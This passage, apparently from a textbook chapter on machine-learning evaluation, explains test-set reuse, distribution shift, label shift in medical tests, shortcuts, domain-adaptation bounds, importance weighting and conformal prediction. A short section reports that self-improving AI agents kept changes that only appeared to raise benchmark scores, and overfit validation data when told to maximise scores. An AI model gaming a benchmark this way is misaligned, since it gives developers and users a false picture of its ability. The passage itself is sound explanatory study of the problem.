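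### Evidence from Kaggle competitions

Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner test because nobody has to collect new images. Kaggle splits each test set into a public part, on which contestants see their scores during the competition, and a private part, which is used to pick the winner. The split is usually random, so if a model does better on the public part by more than chance would explain, contestants probably adapted to the public scores.

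Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private leaderboard scores in 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They found little overfitting, even in a competition with 35,000 submissions. In the competitions scored by accuracy, the top entries' two scores usually differed by less than one percentage point. Large gaps occurred more often than chance would produce, so there was probably some overfitting, but too little to change the competitions' conclusions.

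Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had larger gaps. In one, the organisers did not make an i.i.d. split of the data. In three others, the public or private part had only 90 to 209 examples. The fifth had about 4,000 test examples, but these were brain recordings from only seven people, so it had the same problem as the volunteer example. Roelofs and colleagues recommend at least 10,000 test examples to protect against adaptive overfitting, and suggest that distribution shift may be a more pressing problem than reuse.

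One proposed reason why reuse does so little harm is that popular models make similar mistakes. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. When models are this similar, a sample that overstates one model's accuracy tends to overstate the others' too, so testing 1,000 of them creates far fewer than 1,000 separate chances of a misleading score.

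Having many categories also limits overfitting, because a developer learns less about the correct answer by ruling out one of 1,000 categories than by ruling out one of two. Feldman and colleagues deliberately tried to overfit ImageNet, and their best method gained only about three points from 5,000 scores.

### How researchers judge reuse in 2026

By 2026, AI agents could repeatedly train, score and revise models on their own, so researchers could test a further explanation, that successful recipes are short. Bertran and colleagues had an agent search for good models on eight datasets using a validation set. A second agent condensed the winning recipe into a message of at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a third had to rebuild the model from only that message and the training data. With 32 tokens, the rebuilt models largely matched the originals. Such a short message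 can hold few details about particular validation examples, so the originals can't have depended much on those details.

Overfitting did occur in the experiment when Bertran and colleagues gave the agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. These gains disappeared when another agent rebuilt the models from a short message.

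This is good evidence about why reuse is usually harmless, but the formal bound for 32 tokens is weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, it allows an error of nearly 20 points. Bertran and colleagues get a much tighter bound by telling the agent only whether each model beats the previous best. With 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the allowed error on 5,000 examples grows from 2.4 points for the first model to 4.7 for the last. The agents did at least as well with these one-word answers as with exact scores.

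*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (October 2026) likewise attributes the drops on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet largely to distribution shift. It also reports that researchers still commonly use the test set to choose their models' settings, and that no earlier study had isolated the effect of doing this for every model in a comparison.

The reassuring evidence comes mostly from contests that rank entries by a single score. Language models are now compared on many criteria at once, and Allouah and Duchi (2026) argue in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this weakens the protection. On a leaderboard with a single score, most submissions don't set a record, so a system like the Ladder reveals little about the test set. With ten criteria, many more submissions are the best under some weighting, and each can reveal something about the test set. Allouah and Duchi prove that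 the test set size needed to guarantee accurate results in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, up to a limit.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks with thousands of automated submissions. When the attacker saw an overall score only if it set a new record, the 90th-percentile gap across trials between scores on the reused questions and on fresh ones averaged 4.1 points. When the attacker saw the results by task for every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks, the gap reached 8.4 points. In 95% of those trials, the attacker came first on the reused questions but not on the fresh ones. These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

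Agents that revise themselves may come closer to attacking a benchmark than human developers do, because they query it many times and keep whatever raises the score. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) cites several studies in which such agents often adopted changes that only appeared to help, and then did worse in use. It also notes that benchmark reuse often causes less overfitting than the worst-case theory predicts.

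When a large test set returns a single score and developers aren't trying to exploit it, reuse probably inflates the result by a point or less. Leakage and contamination can inflate it far more, so a developer who suspects inflated scores should look for them first. Reuse is riskier with small test sets, detailed feedback or automated search.

Developers can avoid the problem, however many models they try, if they set aside a final test set from the same original data as the validation set and use it only once. Recht and colleagues knew of no such set for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so they had to collect new images. As a result, nobody could fully separate the effect of reusing the old test sets from the effect of the new images.

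## How a changed distribution alters the error

A final test set that developers use only once gives a sound estimate of a mail filter's error on the distribution the set came from. If the set came from March mail and the mail changes in April, the filter's error can change too, however carefully the developers handled the March data.

Write P for the validation distribution, Q for the deployment distribution, and L_P(h) and L_Q(h) for the model's expected error over each. Then

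L_Q(h) = L̂(h) + [L_P(h) − L̂(h)] + [L_Q(h) − L_P(h)]

The first bracket is the sampling error, which Hoeffding's inequality bounds, and the second is the shift term. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) splits deployment error the same way, into the error on the original distribution and the change in error caused by the new distribution. The equation holds by cancellation, and it is useful because the number of validation examples affects only the first bracket.

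In the earlier example, invoices from unknown senders grow from a tenth of the filter's mail in March to half in April. This raises the filter's error from 5% to 20.6%, so the shift term is 15.6 percentage points.

| March emails in the validation set, 5% of them wrong | Range for the March error at 95% confidence | Error on April's mail |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7% to 9.3% | 20.6% |
| 100,000 | 4.6% to 5.4% | 20.6% |
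| 10,000,000 | 4.96% to 5.04% | 20.6% |

With more data, the developers become more certain of a figure that is wrong for April.

The shift term can also be written as a sum over all pairs of an input and its correct answer:

L_Q(h) − L_P(h) = Σ [Q(x, y) − P(x, y)] · ℓ(h(x), y)

In the example, 40% of the probability moves from everyday mail to invoices. The filter's error rate is 38.9 points higher on invoices (40% against 1.1%), so the shift term is 0.4 × 38.9, or 15.6 points. If the filter had the same error rate on both kinds of mail, the shift term would be zero. The term can also be negative. If invoices fall to 2% of the mail, for example, the error drops to 1.9%. For losses between 0 and 1, the shift term cannot exceed the share of probability that moves, which is 40 points here.

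### Kinds of shift

Researchers classify shifts by which part of the distribution stays the same. The probability of an input x and its answer y together, P(x, y), equals P(x) · P(y | x), where P(y | x) is the probability of y given x. It also equals P(y) · P(x | y). Each standard kind of shift changes one factor in one of these products and leaves the other the same.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
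|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), how common each input is | P(y \| x), the answer for a given input | The company opens a Lisbon office, and more of its mail is in Portuguese |
| Label shift | P(y), how common each answer is | P(x \| y), what spam and legitimate mail look like | The internet provider starts deleting every second spam email |
| Concept shift | P(y \| x) | Possibly nothing | Staff cancel a trade newsletter, and further copies count as spam |

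Concept shift is the hardest kind of change to notice. If the newsletter makes up 3% of the mail and its correct label changes from legitimate to spam, a filter that still delivers every copy goes from 5% error to 8%. The emails look the same as before, so the developers would learn of the change only by labelling new ones.

Zhao warns that these names help diagnose a shift but guarantee nothing. Zhao thinks the most common mistake is to name a shift without checking that the part assumed to be stable has stayed the same. The Lisbon office is a case of covariate shift only if its staff agree with their colleagues about what counts as spam. If they want offers that the head office would delete, P(y | x) has also changed.

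### The same test at a different prevalence

Label shift, a change in how common each class is, can make a test's alarms far less reliable while its accuracy falls much less. Suppose a medical test flags 95% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of people who do not (its specificity). The developers validate it on 1,000 people, half of them ill, and a clinic then uses it to screen 1,000 people, of whom 2% are ill. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, accuracy falls from 87.5% to 80.3%, while the share of alarms that are correct falls from about 83% to 9%.

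| | Validation, 50% ill | Screening, 2% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people who get an alarm | 475 of 500 | 19 of 20 |
| Healthy people who get an alarm | 100 of 500 | 196 of 980 |
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 80.3% |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 83% | 9% |

If π is the prevalence, the share of people who are ill, then

accuracy = 0.95π + 0.80(1 − π)

share of alarms that are correct = 0.95π / [0.95π + 0.20(1 − π)]

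Accuracy therefore stays between 80% and 95% at any prevalence, while the share of alarms that are correct can range from 0 to 100%. Most of the clinic's alarms are false because there are 49 healthy people for every ill one. Negative results become more reliable, however. Only one of the 785 people who test negative is ill.

Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both columns, and so is the AUROC, because it compares a random ill person with a random healthy one, regardless of how many there are of each. A clinic given only these figures would not see the problem. Comparing models by accuracy can mislead too. A "test" that labels everyone healthy is right 50% of the time in the validation set and 98% of the time at the clinic, where it is more accurate than the real test though it detects no cases.

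Prevalence can differ greatly between hospitals. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries. The tumour was malignant in 26% of patients at specialised cancer centres and in 10% at the others. With a test of 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity, 63% of positive results would be correct at the cancer centres and 35% at the others.

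The shift in that study was probably more than a label shift. The models had AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.95 at the cancer centres and between 0.85 and 0.93 at the other centres. A pure label shift leaves the AUROC unchanged, so patients with the same diagnosis probably also differed between the two groups of centres.

### Feedback from the model's own use

Sometimes the model causes the shift. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give two examples in *Performative Prediction*. If a traffic service predicts that a route will be clear, drivers switch to it and congest it, making the prediction wrong. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it and the prediction more likely to come true.

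When a model's forecasts affect what people do, the distribution on which to judge the model does not exist until people use it. Suppose a trip on a certain road takes 60 − f minutes when a service forecasts f minutes, because a short forecast attracts drivers and a long one puts them off. The current model always forecasts 40 minutes, so the trip takes 20. A new model trained on these records forecasts 20 minutes and scores perfectly on held-back days. After its release, the trip takes 40 minutes. If developers retrain the model on the new records, the forecast returns to 40 minutes and the trip to 20.

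If a trip takes 45 − f/2 minutes when the published forecast is f minutes, a forecast of 30 minutes will come true. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts necessarily invalidate themselves. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon answered him in 1954 by showing that some forecast comes true whenever the outcome responds continuously to the published forecast. Repeated retraining converges to such a forecast if people respond weakly enough. In the trip example, starting from a forecast of 20, retraining gives 35, 27.5, 31.25 and so on, approaching 30.

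Traffic forecasters may not need this procedure. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that they have extensive historical data, from which a model can probably learn to allow for rerouting. Drivers also don't want to defeat the forecast, whereas spammers do want to defeat the filter. The more reliably it blocks a message, the more reason they have to reword it.

Feedback can make a useful model look inaccurate. As Van Calster and colleagues explain, doctors use risk models to find patients who need treatment, and successful treatment prevents some of the predicted events. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% risk, and treatment halves that risk. About 15 patients have the event instead of 30, and the model seems to overestimate the risk because nobody observes what would have happened without treatment.

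Using a recommendation model can change people's behaviour in ways that reduce the model's error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, in which a model gets better at predicting people's existing behaviour, from steering, in which its use moves people towards behaviour it predicts well. If a video site's predictions become more accurate after a release, either may be the cause.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

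The shift term depends on the model as well as the two distributions. Two models with equal validation scores can therefore have very different errors when deployed, often because they rely on different cues.

Zhao illustrates this with inputs that have two features, a core feature and a shortcut. The core feature has the same relation to the answer everywhere, while the shortcut's relation to the answer varies from place to place. Suppose one model uses the core feature and gets 95% of cases right, missing the rest because the images are slightly blurred. A second model uses only the shortcut, which agrees with the correct answer in 95% of the validation cases. In a hospital where the shortcut agrees only half the time, the first model still gets 95% right, but the second gets 50%. If the shortcut agrees 10% of the time, the second model does much worse than guessing. A larger validation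 set would still show both models scoring 95%. Data from several hospitals could expose the shortcut, but only if its relation to the answer differs among them.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) retells the case of a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn marks around lesions they judged to be cancerous. In use, the network would help make that judgement, so the marks would not be there yet.

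D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. In the validation images, the ink carried information about the diagnosis, perhaps including things the doctor knew that the image did not otherwise show. A model that ignored the ink would have scored lower, and developers who chose models by validation score would have rejected it.

They distinguish this from underspecification, where both kinds of model get about the same validation score. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on held-back data. The model the developers get may then depend on something arbitrary, such as the random seed, the number a computer uses to generate the random choices in training.

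To look for underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of models that differed only in arbitrary choices and had nearly equal validation scores. They then gave the models stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal particular weaknesses. The models' results diverged in every area tested: computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. A structural failure should affect all the models in a set in much the same way, so the divergence suggests that the training data did not determine which cues the models used. If so, a model can rely on better cues without losing any validation accuracy.

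*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) measures underspecification by how many models can be trained to score similarly on familiar data but behave differently on other data. It concludes that all but the simplest tasks are underspecified to some extent. It also warns that passing a test on shifted data does not guarantee reliability, because a model may have learned a cue that happens to still work under that shift.

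### A hip-fracture model that relied on the hospital

In one medical study, most of a model's validation score came from shortcuts. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a neural network on 17,587 hip X-rays from a New York hospital system. They tested it on 5,970 others, with no patient in both sets, and it detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78.

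The X-rays contained a good deal of information about the hospital. Models trained on the same images identified the scanner model perfectly (AUROC 1.00) and could often tell whether the order for the X-ray was marked "priority" (0.79). Hospital variables like these predicted fractures with an AUROC of 0.89 without any image, and adding the image did not improve the prediction.

To find out what information the fracture model was using, Badgeley and colleagues built smaller test sets of about 410 X-rays, half with fractures and half without. They chose the X-rays without fractures in four ways, which differed in how closely the patients and circumstances matched those of the X-rays with fractures. The closer the match, the less the model could gain from anything except the fracture.

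| How they chose the X-rays without fractures | AUROC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched also on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched also on scanner, order priority and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last figure is no better than guessing (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Badgeley and colleagues conclude that the model's predictions came mainly from the patient and hospital variables.

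The original 0.78 was still a fair estimate for new patients in the same hospital system, where the shortcuts worked. If the hospitals replaced their scanners or used the same one for every patient, the score would probably fall. The matched sets show what the model depended on, but because they are artificial, they do not predict its score at any particular hospital. Relying on such cues can also cause problems when the distribution stays the same. A radiologist who knows that a patient has fallen, and trusts a model that has picked up signs of the fall, counts the same evidence twice.

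Badgeley and colleagues were not trying to build the best possible detector. Only 572 of their training X-rays showed fractures, they shrank each image to 299 by 299 pixels, and software had inferred the diagnoses from radiologists' notes. They also reanalysed a model that Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide, which had twice as many training examples and examined the hip joint at higher resolution. That model had an AUROC of 0.99 on both random and fully matched X-rays, although the matching used fewer variables. Shortcuts are therefore avoidable, but only the matched tests showed which of the two models depended on them.

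### Two worlds with the same data

Developers cannot work out the shift term just by comparing unlabelled emails from April with labelled emails from March. They can often collect the April emails cheaply, since labelling is the expensive part, but they cannot determine the filter's error in April from them unless they also assume something about how the two months are connected.

Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Test*, prove a result of this kind for physical systems such as power grids. Suppose engineers have records of past operating conditions and of how the grid behaved under them. They also have a sample of the conditions it will face in future, but not of its behaviour. They want to know whether it will fail in more than 10% of future cases. Of the future conditions, 15% are of a sort that never occurs in the records, such as the load from huge new data centres. The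 argument runs as follows:

1. In one possible world, the grid copes with all conditions, so its failure rate is 0%.
2. In another, it behaves identically under all the recorded conditions but fails under every new one, so its failure rate is 15%.
3. The engineers' data are the same in both worlds. Any test based on those data therefore raises an alarm with the same probability in both.
4. If the test raises a false alarm in the safe world at most 5% of the time, it also detects the danger in the unsafe world at most 5% of the time.

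The second world is contrived, since real grids rarely fail exactly where the records stop. People believe this because they know something about grids. The proof shows that they need such knowledge to judge the second world unlikely, because the data alone fit both worlds.

Zheng and colleagues' argument relies on conditions that are missing from the records. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, show that the difficulty remains even when the new inputs seem to closely resemble the old ones. For example, the inputs could be many evenly spaced points on a line, numbered in order. The odd-numbered points are the validation inputs, for which the correct answer is always 0, and the even-numbered points are the deployment inputs. Any stretch of the line contains almost the same share of both sets, so they look alike when compared by how their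 points are spread.

In one world, the correct answer for every even-numbered point is 0, and in another it is 1. Each answer a model gives on these points is right in exactly one of the two worlds, so its error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%. If it gets 5% of the deployment cases wrong in one world, it gets 95% wrong in the other. The available data are the same in both worlds, so no method of estimating this model's error from those data can be right in both.

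Both worlds satisfy the covariate shift assumption, because in each a point's label never changes. The assumption does not help because none of the deployment points appears in the validation data. Similarly, few of April's emails repeat one from March word for word, so knowing that identical messages have identical labels helps little. The developers also need similar messages to have similar labels.

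### What unlabelled data can settle

There is a bound on the deployment error that separates what developers can estimate without labels from what they have to assume. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that for any model h in a given class of models,

L_Q(h) ≤ L_P(h) + d/2 + λ

Here d measures the difference between the two input distributions, as far as it matters to models in the class. For any two models, one can work out how often they disagree over P and how often over Q. The largest gap between these two rates, over all pairs of models, is d/2. The other term, λ, is the lowest total of the errors over P and Q that any single model in the class achieves. If h* is the model that achieves it, the proof takes three steps:

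1. Over Q, h is wrong at most as often as h* is wrong plus as often as h and h* disagree.
2. They disagree over Q at most d/2 more often than over P.
3. Over P, they disagree at most as often as h is wrong plus as often as h* is wrong.

Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of h* sum to λ. If the validation error is 5%, d/2 is 4 points and λ is 3 points, the deployment error is at most 12%.

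The developers can estimate d from unlabelled emails by training a classifier to tell March's emails from April's. If the classifier hardly beats guessing, d is probably small. They cannot estimate λ this way, because it depends on April's correct answers. Assuming that λ is small means assuming that one filter could classify both months' emails well, which requires people to have the same idea of spam in both months. In the example of the odd and even points, d is tiny. But if the correct answer for the even points is 1, λ is almost 1 for the class of models in that example, which split the line at a single point, so the bound guarantees nothing.

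The 2010 theorems show that neither a small d nor a small λ is enough without the other, even under covariate shift. If only one is small, any learning method can face a situation where it has at least an even chance of producing a model that is wrong at least half the time. Having both is enough, even for a method that just picks the model with the fewest mistakes on the labelled data. A small λ requires one model that does well on both distributions, not just in deployment. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports a result by Ben-David and Urner that even when d is zero and some model in the class makes no mistakes in deployment, the number of examples needed to find a good model can grow without limit, however simple the class.

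Zheng and colleagues name two assumptions, either of which could connect the old data to the new and allow a correction for the shift. The first is that every new condition also occurs in the old records, together with a model of how much more or less common each has become. The second is that failures look the same in both periods, as do successes, and only their proportions change. Unlabelled data can help check whether the new conditions occur in the old records, but not whether the same conditions still lead to the same outcomes.

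These impossibility results apply only while nobody has labelled any deployment cases. A random audit of April's mail provides such labels, so the developers can use it to measure the filter's error whichever world the company is in. Until April's mail arrives, they have to rely on an assumption that connects it to March's, supported by whatever they know about the company.

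## What can be inferred when the shift is known or limited

Developers who know how the mail will change, or that it will change only a little, can infer something about the error on April's mail before labeling any of it. If only the mix of familiar kinds of input changes, they can estimate the new error. Under weaker assumptions, they can only give a range for the error or predict which of several models will do best.

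### Reweighting the validation examples

Suppose testers have recorded 10,000 calls at the office where 95% are voice calls and 5% are faxes, and want the call-forwarding program's failure rate at the office with the 70/30 mix. If each kind of call fails equally often at both offices, they can weight each recorded call by how much more common its kind is at the new office:

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

A voice call gets a weight of 0.70/0.95, or 0.74, and a fax gets 0.30/0.05, or 6. The estimate of the deployment error is then the weighted average loss:

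L̂_w(h) = (1/n) · [w(x₁) · ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + w(xₙ) · ℓ(h(xₙ), yₙ)]

Weighting each validation example's loss by Q(x)/P(x) is called importance weighting. The expected value of the weighted average is L_Q(h), because multiplying P(x) by Q(x)/P(x) gives Q(x). If 10 of the 9,500 voice calls and 25 of the 500 faxes failed, the unweighted failure rate is 0.35%. With weights of 0.74 for voice calls and 6 for faxes, the rate is (10 × 0.74 + 25 × 6)/10,000, or 1.57%.

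Uneven weights make the estimate less precise, because a few examples count for a lot. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

The effective sample size here is about 4,300, so the 10,000 calls are roughly as informative as 4,300 calls recorded at the new office. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly the same formula to set the weights for an election forecast.

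The formula is only a rule of thumb, since it ignores which examples the program fails on. Here most failures are on faxes, which have the large weights, so the estimate depends mainly on 500 calls. It is about as precise as an estimate from 1,700 of the new office's calls, with a margin of about 0.6 percentage points on either side of 1.57%. Testers who know about the new office in advance would do better to record more faxes.

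The effective sample size can fall sharply when a kind of input is rare in the validation set. If a kind makes up 0.1% of the validation examples and 30% of the inputs in use, each example of it gets a weight of 300, and the effective sample size of 10,000 validation examples is about 110. If a kind is missing from the validation set, weighting cannot correct for it. For example, if a new office also makes video calls and the validation set has none, the weighted average leaves them out, and the omission cannot be detected from the result.

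Nobody has a list of the kinds of email and their frequencies, so developers must estimate the weights. They can, for example, train a classifier to tell March emails from April emails, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives an email a probability p of being from April, the email's weight is p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.75 gives a weight of 3. This method requires no labels for the April emails, but the weights are accurate only if the classifier's probabilities are. Errors matter most when p is close to 1, because raising p from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles the weight.

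Reweighting also fails if the inputs within a category change. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2023) measured the effects of both this change and a change in how common each category is. They built a dataset called LAIONet from 822,000 web images, chosen by their captions alone, covering 915 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Models trained on ImageNet scored 5 to 12 percentage points lower on LAIONet, even with every category counted equally. Weighting the categories by how common they are in LAIONet lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points.

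Developers who had only ImageNet's test images and LAIONet's category frequencies could have predicted much of the second drop. Shirali and Hardt got consistent results when they applied those frequencies to ImageNet. But no weighting by category would have predicted the first drop, because the pictures within each category differed between the two datasets. The people who filtered ImageNet saw each picture before accepting it, and Shirali and Hardt argue that this favoured stereotypical ones. LAIONet's images were significantly more varied than ImageNet's in almost two-thirds of the categories.

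### A limit on how far the distribution moves

Developers who cannot say what will change may still be willing to assume that not much will. To turn this into a bound, they need a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The usual one is the total variation distance, which *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines as

TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all sets A

Here A can be any set of inputs with their answers, such as "invoices that are spam". The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. It equals the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so for losses between 0 and 1 it limits the size of the shift term:

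|L_Q(h) − L_P(h)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

The shift raises error most for a model that is always wrong on the cases that become more common and always right on the rest. Its error rises by exactly the amount of probability that moves to those cases.

For the two offices, the distance is 0.25, so the bound shows only that a program with a failure rate of 0.345% at the old office has a rate of at most 25.3% at the new one. The actual rate is 1.57%. The bound is much higher because it must also hold for a program that fails on every fax, whose failure rate would rise from 5% to 30%.

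The bound can be much looser than this because it counts every difference between the distributions, including those that do not affect the model. For example, March and April emails never share a date. If the date is part of the input, the distance is 1 and the bound allows any error from 0 to 100%, even for a filter that ignores dates. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line* that such bounds limit how far accuracy can move but don't predict where within those limits it will end up.

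The distance is also hard to estimate. Two random samples of 1,000 March emails would share almost no messages, so comparing them message by message would suggest a distance near 1, even though both came from the same distribution. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes estimating the distance as impractical without the two probability densities, which nobody has for email.

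A sample can easily show that the distance is large. If some rule flags 10% of March's mail and 30% of April's, the distance is at least about 0.2, apart from sampling error. To use the bound, developers need an upper limit on the distance, which requires a guarantee that no rule separates the months by more than that limit. Unlabelled emails provide no information about changes in the correct answers, which also count towards the distance. In practice, developers usually assume the size of the shift.

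### Prediction sets with a stated coverage

Instead of estimating an average error, developers can have a model give a range or set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, called the coverage. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the early 2000s, does this for any model. Suppose a courier company's model predicts delivery times, and the developers want 90% coverage from 99 held-back deliveries. They proceed as follows:

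1. They record how many minutes each of the 99 predictions was off.
2. They sort these errors and take the 90th smallest, say 12 minutes. In general, for n examples and a coverage of 1 − α, they take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
3. They add and subtract 12 minutes from each new prediction, so a forecast of 40 minutes becomes a range of 28 to 52.

If the 99 old deliveries and the new one are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the range contains the true time. A spam filter can use the same method to return "spam", "legitimate" or both.

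The guarantee holds even for a bad model, which gets wider ranges. But the 90% is an average, like the expected error, so coverage could be 97% for city deliveries and only 60% for rural ones. The guarantee also requires exchangeability, so by itself it does not apply to a month in which the deliveries change.

Barber and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that needs no such assumption. Let R be the list of all the errors, including the new one, and let Rⁱ be the list after swapping the new case with the i-th old case. Developers choose a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each old case before seeing the data, and use a weighted version of step 2. Then

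coverage ≥ 1 − α − [w̃₁ · TV(R, R¹) + … + w̃ₙ · TV(R, Rⁿ)]

where w̃ᵢ is wᵢ divided by (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1). If the data are exchangeable, no swap changes the distribution of the list, so the coverage is the full 1 − α. Otherwise the loss depends on how much the swaps matter, especially those with highly weighted cases.

When independent cases drift gradually, the natural choice is to give older cases less weight. Suppose each case gets 0.99 times the weight of the next newer one, and the distribution moves by at most ε in total variation from one case to the next. Barber and colleagues show that coverage then falls by at most 2ε/(1 − 0.99), which is 2 percentage points if ε is 0.0001 and 20 if ε is 0.001. After a sudden change, the loss is at most 0.99ᵏ, where k is the number of cases since the change, or about 37 points after 100 cases and 5 after 300. This weighting also limits the effective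 sample size to about 200, however many old records the company has.

Barber and colleagues tested a version of conformal prediction that gives more weight to recent cases. They used electricity data from two Australian states, recorded every half hour from 1996 to 1999. The model predicted how much electricity passed between the states, with a target coverage of 90%. At each of 3,444 time points, apart from an initial stretch, it used only earlier data. Ordinary conformal prediction achieved 85.2% coverage, falling short mainly in the middle of the period, when the transfers were less predictable. Shuffling the records raised its coverage to 89.9%. With the records in their original order, the weighted version achieved 89.0%.

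In the election forecast, the shift was between places. Barber and colleagues used 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the change in the Democratic vote in 1,957 other counties, as if the eastern counties had reported first. Without weights, the predicted ranges contained the true change in only 74.3% of those other counties.

Barber and colleagues point out that choosing sensible weights takes only a rough idea of the change. Someone who expects gradual drift can give recent cases more weight without knowing how fast the drift is. Stating the resulting guarantee is harder because it requires a value for ε. Barber and colleagues also acknowledge that if a new case bears no resemblance to the old ones, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

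Measuring the shift with a different distance can preserve some guarantees. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest difference between two distributions in the chance of falling below any one threshold. If a courier's errors are always an even number of seconds one month and an odd number the next, the total variation distance is 1, but the chance of an error below 12 minutes hardly changes. In one of the paper's examples, the total variation bound allows for a loss of 200 percentage points, which guarantees nothing, while the new bound still supports a range with 90% coverage. The new bound is tighter, but developers still have to justify a limit on how much the errors will change.

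### Accuracy on the line

Even when developers can't predict a model's accuracy in use, they may be able to predict which model will do best. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested each on held-back data from its training distribution and on data from elsewhere. Models that did better on the held-back data nearly always did better on the data from elsewhere. When one accuracy is plotted against the other, the models lie close to a straight line, a pattern researchers call "accuracy on the line".

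The line is straight only after a change of scale that stretches the differences near 0% and 100%. With Φ⁻¹ as the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, the relation is

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on Q) = a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on P) + b

The simple model of image difficulty that Recht and colleagues proposed for CIFAR-10 is the case where a = 1. The table gives some of Miller and colleagues' results. An R² of 1 means the points lie exactly on a line, and 0 means there is no linear relation.

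| Data for training and validation | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A later rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt ImageNet test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, models first trained on ImageNet | Other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

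Developers need to locate the line before they can use it to predict a filter's accuracy. Suppose they have labelled enough April mail to measure two old filters, and one fell from 90% accuracy in March to 80% in April, while the other fell from 95% to 88%. The line through these points predicts that a new filter with 98% accuracy in March will have about 94% in April. Without April labels, they can use the pattern only to rank the filters.

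A close fit across a wide range of accuracies is also less useful for choosing between similar models. A line that runs from 60% to 98% may fit a thousand models well without predicting whether a model with 95.3% will beat one with 95.0%. D'Amour and colleagues found large differences in stress test results among models with nearly equal validation scores.

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested whether model rankings carry over to a dataset with entirely different categories. They built one the size of ImageNet from web images, without human labellers, and retrained nine influential kinds of image model on it from scratch, with the same tuning budget for each. The models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each model's relative improvement over earlier ones was similar, although accuracies ran from about 40% to 60% instead of 57% to 85%.

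This is good evidence that ImageNet identified better ways of building image models. It doesn't show that a finished model keeps its rank on new data, because every model in the experiment was first trained on the new data. LAIONet tests this more directly, since Shirali and Hardt did not retrain the models. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite both datasets as cases where accuracy fell sharply but rankings stayed stable. They conclude that ImageNet scores support claims about how models rank much better than claims about their accuracy on other images.

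### When the better model does worse

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On images of breast tissue from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The hospitals stained and scanned the tissue differently. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Adding a certain kind of random noise to CIFAR-10 images also broke the pattern.

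Later work suggests that the pattern is common partly because of which shifts researchers have tested. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on a harmful shortcut, and show that the pattern disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined still show the pattern, so they argue that these datasets are a poor test of whether models depend on shortcuts. They recommend looking for data from natural disruptions, such as a pandemic.

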